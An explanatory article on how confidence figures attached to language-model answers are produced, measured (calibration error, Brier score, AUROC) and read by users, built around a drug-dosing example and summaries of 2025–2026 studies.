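# Telling users how far to trust a language model's answer in high-stakes settings

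## What confidence, reliability, trust and reliance mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent answers whether or not the answers are right. People ask them about medicines, contracts and savings, where acting on a mistake can do serious harm. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. One proposed safeguard is to show a number beside each answer, such as "90% confident", to help readers judge how far to trust the answer. Whether the number helps depends on what it measures and how readers use it.

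### A figure for one answer and a figure for a system

A doctor on a night shift asks a language model what dose of cefepime to give a 25-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and whose kidneys stopped producing urine a day ago. Cefepime is an antibiotic that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, and it can harm the nervous system when it builds up. The model recommends a dose and adds "90% confident". What can the doctor conclude from that figure?

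*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of six chatbots on this case (without the 90% mark, which is imaginary) and two paediatric ones between July and September 2025. When one investigator repeated the same prompt to the same chatbot, some of the daily doses matched exactly and others differed by as much as 1000%. On average, 37% of the responses acknowledged any uncertainty, ranging from all of Claude's to none of ChatGPT's. Models have changed since then, but the doctor would face the same question even with a much better one.

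A confidence figure is a number or grade attached to one answer as an estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct. If a model recommends a dose to a doctor with 90% confidence, the figure doesn't mean that the dose is within a tenth of the ideal, that the model gets nine in ten medical questions right, or that it would give the same dose nine times if asked ten times. Nobody can verify the estimate from a single case, because the dose is either right or wrong. Testing it requires checking all the answers the model marked 90%, about nine in ten of which should be right. The doctor knows from the figure that this answer belongs to that group, but not whether anyone has checked the group.

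Whether an answer counts as correct depends on the standard used to judge it. Hambrick and colleagues counted a dose as fully concordant only if the amount, interval and infusion time all matched a consensus they had drawn from published research and their own clinical experience. Claude's recommendations scored 69.3% by that standard, but 27.7% against Lexicomp, a drug reference common in hospitals. A confidence figure could therefore be accurate under one standard and far off under the other. A 90% confidence figure also doesn't indicate how serious a mistake would be. A wrong answer could mean a slightly low dose or a tenfold overdose.

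Developers get confidence figures by asking the model how sure it is (stated confidence), by reading the probability it assigned to the text it generated (token probability), or by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many answers agree (sampling agreement).

A reliability figure, such as accuracy on a test set, by contrast describes a system over many answers. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, a study of medication errors in children's prescriptions, the accuracy of four models ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%. A doctor cannot assume that such a figure applies to a particular patient. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, a study using data from geriatric patients, found that answers got worse as kidney function fell and the number of medicines rose. An average over all patients would therefore overstate the system's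 reliability for a patient whose kidneys have failed.

Engineers also use "reliability" to mean much that accuracy doesn't cover. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It measures reliability separately from accuracy, by testing whether a system gives the same result when run again, whether it still performs well when conditions change, whether its failures are predictable, and how severe they are. Two systems with equal accuracy can differ in all these ways. For example, one may fail on a known kind of task, where users can be on guard, while the other fails at random.

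### When a question is high-stakes

A question is high-stakes when a wrong answer would do serious harm or be impossible to undo, and the person asking cannot easily check it. Questions about a drug dose, the deadline for filing a lawsuit or whether to move a pension meet both conditions. A bug in a program may do serious harm, but running the program often exposes it. Stakes depend more on the question than on the field. For example, asking how much cefepime to give a patient has higher stakes than asking what it treats.

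*From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on legal liability for clinical AI, identifies paediatric care as the most acute case. Medication errors are about as common in children as in adults but have more potential for harm, because children's doses must be adjusted for weight, age and maturity within narrow margins. A small child also cannot question or refuse a wrong recommendation.

When people can't check an adviser's answers, they miss individual errors and also can't learn whether the adviser deserves their trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered hard two-option questions, half of them about physics, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In some conditions the adviser was a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, and in others it was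 one that always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Nobody's health depended on these puzzles, but the doctor on the night shift is closer to the group without feedback, since a patient may recover or worsen days later and for many reasons.

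A dependable confidence figure on each answer could let reviewers spend their time on the doubtful ones. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* that without such figures, experts may have to review every output, which removes much of the benefit of automation.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of confidence figures. Calibration is how closely the figures match the share of answers that turn out correct. Discrimination is how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones. The common measures all need two inputs for each answer $i$: the confidence figure $p_i$, between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

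Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by their confidence figures. In each bin $B_m$ it compares the average figure with the share of correct answers, then averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect, but the result depends on how the analyst draws the bins. If a bin is wide enough to include both overconfident and underconfident answers, their errors can cancel out.

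The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between figure and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

It responds to calibration and discrimination together.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher figure; AUROC is how often you would win. A coin flip scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Writing $p^{+}$ for the figure on the correct answer and $p^{-}$ for the figure on the wrong one, and counting a tie as half a win, as Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, does:

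$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

Some papers omit the formula's second term. This is harmless when ties are rare, but models often repeat a few round numbers, which creates many ties and makes the omission matter a lot.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 80 answers a confidence of 90%, and 68 of these are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 60%, and 10 of these are right. The share correct is 0.85 in the first group and 0.50 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. For the Brier score, the 68 right answers in the first group contribute 0.01 each and the 12 wrong ones 0.81 each. In the second group, the 10 right answers contribute 0.16 each and the 10 wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 15.6, or 0.156 per answer.

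For AUROC there are 78 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, which make 1,716 pairs. The correct answer has the higher figure in 680 pairs, the two tie in 916, and the wrong answer is higher in 120. Counting ties as half gives 1,138 out of 1,716, or about 0.66. (Without the ties the result would be 0.40, apparently worse than a coin flip.)

If every answer carried the same confidence mark of 78%, the model's overall accuracy, the calibration error would be zero, but the marks would not help users decide which answers to check.

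| Marks on the 100 answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Wrong answers found by checking 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 80 answers, 60% on 20 | 0.06 | 0.156 | 0.66 | 10 (the 20 marked lowest) |
| 85% on 80 answers, 50% on 20 | 0 | 0.152 | 0.66 | 10 (the 20 marked lowest) |
| 78% on all 100 | 0 | 0.172 | 0.50 | 4 or 5 (any 20) |

The middle row shows the effect of recalibration. The confidence figures are now exactly right on average, but every answer is still in the same group. The 12 wrong answers that were marked "90%" are now marked "85%", and nothing distinguishes them from the 68 right answers in their group.

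Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination should come first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, want every benchmark to report calibration and call AUROC, which measures discrimination, less useful for deployment. They argue that two models which are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one flags its errors. But flagging errors requires discrimination. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence scores don't show which answers are likely to be wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same point using a constant confidence of 60% and recommend putting discrimination first. They are right when the goal is to choose which answers to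 check. Calibration matters when someone must decide whether a particular risk is acceptable. A doctor who would act at 95% confidence but not at 85% needs the number to be accurate.

The divergence appears in real measurements. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared methods of producing confidence figures for the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on the same multiple-choice test. One existing method had a calibration error of 8.2% and an AUROC of 56.5%, barely above chance. Another had a worse calibration error, 13.5%, but a much better AUROC, 78.2%. Anyone choosing between the two by calibration error would have picked the first, which barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.66 is somewhat low but plausible, since Yona and colleagues found values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in published work on factual questions. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model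 with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant losing 52% of the correct ones.

All three measures describe a system's reliability over many answers so, like accuracy, they can mislead about a single case. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested each of six models from 2025 or earlier on 2,000 medical exam questions. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Averaged over the models, calibration error ranged from 0.041 in one specialty to 0.141 in another, so a stated confidence of 90% could be a better guide to accuracy in dermatology than in preventive medicine.

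### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust and reliance concern the user rather than the model. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) follows the researchers Lee and See in defining trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as a behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. They measure reliance by recording whether people accept or act on an answer, or how far they move towards it. For example, a doctor who plans to prescribe 2 grams a day, reads a recommendation of 4 and settles on 3 has moved halfway towards the recommendation.

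Trust and reliance don't always match. A doctor may distrust a chatbot and still use the dose it suggests because no pharmacist is on duty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, whatever its accuracy. The gap between users' confidence in an answer and the model's own measured confidence is called the calibration gap.

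Accepting or rejecting an answer that is right or wrong gives four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. The table also counts users as over-relying if they already believed a wrong answer and accepted it when the model repeated it, even though the model didn't change their answer. Many experiments therefore record the user's answer before and after the advice, and some count only the cases where the user and the model at first disagreed.

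Trust scores cannot show whether a person accepted or rejected a particular answer, or whether that answer was right. Zhou and colleagues gave some of their 500 participants detailed information about the risks of using chatbots for health questions, and gave the others only a standard disclaimer. Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 with the risk information and 3.13 without it. Participants' confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot did not rise, and the experiment did not measure whether they rejected more wrong answers.

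A user who accepts all 100 answers over-relies in 22 cases and under-relies in none. If a warning makes the same user suspicious enough to reject half of the answers at random, over-reliance falls to 11 cases, but counting only those cases would miss the 39 right answers the user also rejected. Rejecting only the 20 answers marked "60%" would have reduced over-reliance to 12 cases, with only 10 right answers rejected.

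*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested interventions on 400 people working on law-school logic questions and estimates of the number of beans in a jar. The interventions reduced over-reliance mostly by reducing reliance in general. A disclaimer telling people to verify the answer improved appropriate reliance, but only on the logic questions. Explanations can also increase reliance indiscriminately. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users accepted 58% of the wrong answers with one kind of explanation and 54% with another, because the explanations made them more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right.

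Relying less on all answers, right or wrong, can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. Counting only those two errors, rejecting half of the 100 answers at random is better than accepting them all once a wrong acceptance is about three and a half times as bad as a wrong rejection. A drug dose may well pass that threshold, depending on what the user does after rejecting the answer. A doctor who calls a pharmacist loses a few minutes, while one who falls back on the standard dose for healthy kidneys may cause an overdose that the rejected answer would have prevented.

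## How a confidence figure is produced and how accurate it is

Several procedures could have produced the "90% confident" beside the cefepime dose. They don't all measure the same thing, so the same answer from the same model can get 90% with one procedure and 60% with another.

### Token probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the $L$ tokens it actually wrote gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ to the question $x$:

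$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities tends to be small when the answer is long, so developers often use the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/L}$, where $L$ is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 have a product of 0.68 and a geometric mean of 0.88.

Both numbers measure how likely the model was to write those words, not how likely the words are to be true. "2 g once daily" and "2 grams every 24 hours" are the same dose, but the probability is split between them, so each wording can get a low figure even when the model always recommends that dose.

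According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, raw models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the training that turns them into chat assistants harms their calibration even when it improves their accuracy. Outsiders often can't use token probability. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of 16 methods, omits it for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 because those models don't expose it.

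### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest figure to get. A developer can ask for it along with the answer or in a follow-up question, and the model generates it as text, just as it generates the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it.

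On easy factual questions, a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The confidence stated with each answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. These values are rough because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude only eight.

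When a model's stated confidence is wrong, it is usually too high. It can also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. In the dialogues studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence shifted mostly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it varied with the length of the conversation. A variant asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence figure. This figure was generally higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer, and barely changed when the user repeated the question or agreed.

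### Sampling agreement

Sampling agreement needs some randomness in the choice of tokens, so that repeated answers can differ. For an original answer $a$ and $K$ further answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$, the figure is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This measures how stable the answer is. It works when a model without the relevant knowledge guesses differently each time, as some chatbots did when they gave a new cefepime dose on each run.

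Sampling agreement fails when the model has learned something false, because the same error then appears in every sample and gets the highest confidence figure. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per question. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors appeared in all three, as did two of Claude's eight. Sampling agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude, well below the AUROC of stated confidence. Some of that gap may be due to the small number of samples, since three extra answers allow only four possible figures, which creates many ties.

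The comparison can have a different result with more samples. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran four models 20 times on each of 94 multiple-choice cases. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of samples that gave the most common answer had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.532 for the confidence stated in the first reply. The two measures were nearly equal for GPT-5 (0.740 and 0.719), and stated confidence was slightly better for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.706 compared with 0.668). With 94 cases, only the difference for Gemini is too large to attribute to chance.

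Han and colleagues also combined the two signals by multiplying each option's share of the samples by the average confidence stated for it. If option A appears in 12 of 20 samples with an average confidence of 80%, its score is 48. The top score had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, including 0.826 for Gemini. But the researchers designed and tested this score on the same 94 cases, so it still needs testing on new ones. Meyer and colleagues simply averaged stated confidence and agreement, and found no reliable benefit.

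Repeated sampling is also slow. GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to reply once to a radiology case, and about half an hour to produce 20 replies one after another. Han and colleagues judged that about ten samples were enough, but those still took GPT-5 almost 16 minutes, which is longer than a doctor on a night shift is likely to wait.

### Trained estimators and ratings by other models

A language model computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers as it writes. A developer with access to these numbers can collect many answers, mark each one right or wrong, and train a small program to predict the mark from the numbers. The program's output for a new answer is the confidence figure. It measures how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity during the right answers in the training set. The method usually fails when it is used on other kinds of questions, where this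 resemblance no longer indicates whether an answer is right.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, tested confidence estimators on medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. Six open-weight models with 4 to 33 billion parameters produced 347,496 answers with written-out reasoning. The researchers trained the estimators on ten question sets and tested them on six others.

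| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Best discrimination among estimators using internal activity | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Separate model reading the written reasoning | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| The same, with the division into steps built in | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |

Even with the best AUROC here, a right answer gets a higher confidence figure than a wrong one only about two times in three. More elaborate estimators did not reliably beat simple ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suspect that the summarised internal activity they used does not contain enough information to do better.

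The separate model in the table, which was trained on marked answers, is one example of using another model to rate an answer. Developers can also skip the training and ask a general chatbot to judge the answer, but the result then depends on how well the chatbot judges. Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check 100 biographical claims against Wikipedia articles. It labelled 20 as contradicted by the article, but the researchers overturned 15 of those labels after reading the 20 themselves.

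A plausible wrong answer is especially hard to rate. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave models ready-made answers and asked for the probability that each was correct. The models rated right answers only 5.6 percentage points higher than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a right answer with the standard form raised the rating by 11.4 points, about twice that gap. When a model had got the question wrong itself, it rated its wrong answer about as highly as the right one.

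### How the procedure changes the figure

Many decisions remain after a method is chosen, and they can change the confidence figure as much as the choice of method does. In their main experiment, Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and varied only the measurement. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short questions, for 20 combinations. Each model was asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang then measured the token probability of that answer twice, once after the full prompt and once after the question alone.

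For the same answers, the token probability averaged 0.732 after the full prompt and 0.149 after the bare question. The ranking of the answers also changed, with an AUROC of 0.757 after the full prompt and 0.568 after the bare question. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it looks better than token probability after the bare question but worse after the full prompt. This may explain some of the disagreement between published comparisons of the two.

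Most of the shift came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess without mentioning confidence was enough to eliminate the apparent advantage of stated confidence. The answer format also mattered. When the models picked a lettered option instead of writing an answer, the AUROC comparison moved by only 0.043 on average and the ranking never changed.

The rule for marking answers correct also affects how accurate the confidence figures appear, because a right answer with a high figure looks like overconfidence if it is marked wrong. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. When they required an exact match instead, measured accuracy fell by 10.6 percentage points, although the answers and their confidence figures were the same. In a study by Meyer and colleagues, automatic marking put DeepSeek's accuracy at 86%, partly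 because it rejected answers such as "Hazell" where the reference was "James Hazell". After the researchers checked the supposed errors by hand and dropped one disputed question, accuracy was 90.9%.

Rewording the question that asks for a confidence figure can change the figure enough to affect how an answer is handled. Meyer and colleagues took 99 fixed answers from each model and asked about their correctness in equivalent ways, such as asking for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracting it from one. The confidence figures moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80%. If a hospital showed answers above 80% to doctors and sent the rest to a pharmacist, rewording the question would change where 4 to 9 answers in every 100 went.

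### How accurate current figures are

In early results on medical questions, a model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its answer was right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 questions (655 licensing-exam questions and two rephrasings of each). Stated confidence averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. GPT-4o had the widest gap, 5.4 points. Weaker models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B, for example, was right 46% of the time but stated about 76% confidence.

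Later models were better calibrated on the exam questions that Boie and colleagues used. The calibration error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, compared with 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. But the study reports no measure of discrimination, so a doctor can't tell from Claude's low calibration error whether its confidence was generally lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

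Good calibration on one set of questions also does not carry over to harder ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best-calibrated model in the first medical test, but on the ultrasound cases of Han and colleagues, its first replies were right 49% of the time and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.340, or 34 percentage points. GPT-5's error was 0.176. The prompts differed between the two studies, and the ultrasound study included images, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the larger error.

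ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, compared 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of these were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The others tested spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic and recall of single words from well-known books. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each.

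The researchers compared the Brier scores with 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and writes 25% each time. Five models did worse. The benchmark is a little unfair, because a model that is right more often than a guesser has more ways to lose points. It is more informative to compare each model's score with the $a(1-a)$ it would get by writing its average accuracy $a$ beside every answer. The last column of the table gives that value, calculated from the published accuracies.

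| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with one flat figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

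The confidence figures from Claude Opus 4.6 and the volunteer scored much better than repeating one figure for every answer would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures scored about the same as writing "69%" every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's figures, which clustered around 25% or between 80% and 100%, scored much worse than a single repeated figure would have. It was one of the newer models tested, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good figures. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation.

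Results vary among more recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several on reading charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and its accuracy was 97.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8%, but its accuracy was 84.3%. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol, but its stated confidence averaged 89.3%. A user who sees "98%" therefore needs to know which model produced it to judge how far to trust it.

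Sánchez also gave six models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, such as credit memos and committee minutes. GPT-5.6-sol was right 82.9% of the time when the folder held only the relevant documents and 78.9% when it also held irrelevant ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 67.5%. According to the paper, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The test is small, and some of its conclusions depend on how the grading program marked the answers.

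A model can also estimate its chances of solving a problem before it starts. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. That is respectable given that the model had already left out the problems it thought it was unlikely to settle, which would probably have been the easiest to tell apart from the rest.

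Developers could fill some of the gaps by publishing calibration results, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Different kinds of doubt in one number

A confidence figure of 60% beside a cefepime dose could have several causes, and each calls for a different response. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, it should look the answer up or decline to answer. If the question leaves out something that changes the dose, such as whether the patient is on dialysis, the model should ask for it. If several dosing schedules are acceptable and the model is spreading its probability over them, it can give any of them.

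Researchers often divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the situation. *Why Don't You Know?* uses a finer division and tests it with 539 sets of three matched questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another has more than one, for example "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is too vague to answer without clarification.

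The confidence figure is too low when a question has several valid answers. If $N$ answers are equally good, a model that treats them equally gives each a probability of $1/N$, so a valid answer to the Civil War question gets 50%. Repeated samples also disagree because they can contain different valid answers. Right answers then get figures similar to those of wrong answers. GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.921 on questions with one valid answer and 0.625 on questions with several.

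Vague questions, by contrast, push the figure up. The models usually picked one reading and answered it consistently, so token probabilities and agreement between samples were high. GPT-4.1 didn't ask for clarification on any of the 539 vague questions, but it hadn't been instructed to. If the doctor forgets to mention that the patient is on dialysis, all 20 samples might give the same dose, one meant for a patient who isn't on dialysis and wrong for this one.

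Newer models had the same problem. The study scored GPT-5.6's confidence figures on a scale where 1 means that they rank answers perfectly from best to worst and 0 means that they do no better than chance. The model's stated confidence scored 0.478 on single-answer questions, 0.209 on questions with several answers, and 0.387 on a mix of single-answer and vague questions. One measure of sampling agreement scored 0.623, 0.180 and 0.202 respectively.

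### What recalibration can and cannot repair

If only 75% of the answers that a model gives with 90% confidence are correct, a developer can adjust the confidence figures. The developer first compares the figures with how often the model is right on held-out data, which consists of questions with known answers that were not used to build the system. The developer then fits a correction and applies it to the confidence figures for new answers.

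A common correction is temperature scaling. For a single confidence figure $p$ it can take the form

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

where $p'$ is the new figure and $T$ is a number chosen to fit the held-out data. With $T = 2$, each figure's odds shrink to their square root. A figure of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A figure of 98% has odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Values of $T$ below 1 push figures away from 50%, which helps an underconfident model.

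Rescaling confidence figures can remove much of a model's systematic overconfidence, but it leaves the answers ranked in the same order. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for a small Llama model on questions that invite common misconceptions, rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.386 to 0.154 and left the AUROC at 0.794. On trivia questions, another rescaling method cut the error to 0.013, which is close to perfect, but the AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance.

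Recalibration can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. It also can't distinguish a vague question from a gap in the model's knowledge when both produce the same confidence figure.

The correction is specific to the procedure it was fitted on. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token probabilities read after one prompt did not work for another prompt, and a correction can also fail in a new field. Within a field, a single correction for all questions can hide overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others. Boie and colleagues found a threefold difference in calibration error between medical specialties, so a hospital might want a separate correction for each specialty.

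Correcting confidence figures separately for each specialty takes a lot of data. If 100 held-out answers have a confidence figure of 90% and 90 of them are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. Narrowing that range to two percentage points either way takes roughly 860 reliably graded answers with a 90% figure in each specialty.

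## How people interpret a confidence figure and how it changes their trust

Suppose a hospital has collected all those graded answers, and the "90% confident" beside the cefepime dose is accurate to within two points. The number still helps the doctor only if the doctor understands it as its developers intended. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied how ordinary users read and react to such numbers. They interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States.

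### What "85% confident" means to a user

The interviewees looked at a mock conversation about the side effects of a medicine. One of the chatbot's replies had high confidence and the next had low confidence. Different versions showed the confidence level with a label, a percentage (85% and 30%), a symbol with a drop-down, or more cautious wording for the low-confidence reply.

Everyone interviewed wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One person assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between interpretations during the same interview.

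Each reading would lead the doctor to check something different if the cefepime answer were marked 85%.

| What the doctor takes 85% to mean | What that implies about the answer | What the doctor would check |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is 85% likely to be right | About 15 in 100 answers with this mark are wrong | The whole answer, if a 15% risk is too high |
| 85% of the content is right | Some detail, such as the interval between doses, is wrong | Each detail, until the error turns up |
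| 85% of the answer matches its source | Most of the advice is in the source, which may be wrong or about other patients | The source, and whether it fits this patient |
| The system has already checked the answer | The dose is safe to use | Nothing |

Whether a confidence figure refers to the whole answer or to each claim in it matters more for long answers. Suppose an answer makes ten claims that are equally likely to be right, and that errors are independent. If the whole answer has an 85% chance of being free of errors, each claim has about a 98.4% chance of being right, since $0.984^{10} \approx 0.85$. If instead each claim has an 85% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. Errors in real answers often occur together, which would narrow the difference, but a user who applies a per-claim figure to the whole answer could still be far too optimistic.

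Users can't tell what a confidence figure means from the number alone, because developers calculate different things. Some tools, for example, score how well each phrase matches a source document. Warren and colleagues suggest telling users what a figure represents and where it comes from, but their experiment didn't test whether that corrects the misreadings. The interviews involved only eight people, all under 30, so they can't show how common each reading is.

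Respondents to the survey, from May 2025, most wanted confidence information where mistakes have serious consequences. Knowing when a chatbot is unsure was important to 79% of them for health advice, 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial decisions, compared with 42% for role-playing and entertainment. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Nearly 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did.

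### How a figure changes first impressions

In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure medicine. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of the correct 100 mg.

One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of these additions:

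- a label giving high or low confidence
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- the high or low label in a more prominent chat bubble
- icons for sources
- icons for sources, with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt

The researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so the confidence level did not indicate which answers were right. Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated their trust and overall impression again.

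Before they learned which answers were right, participants could barely tell them apart, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Participants who saw an expression of confidence rated answers at 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. These expressions were meaningless, but they affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both differences are small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation.

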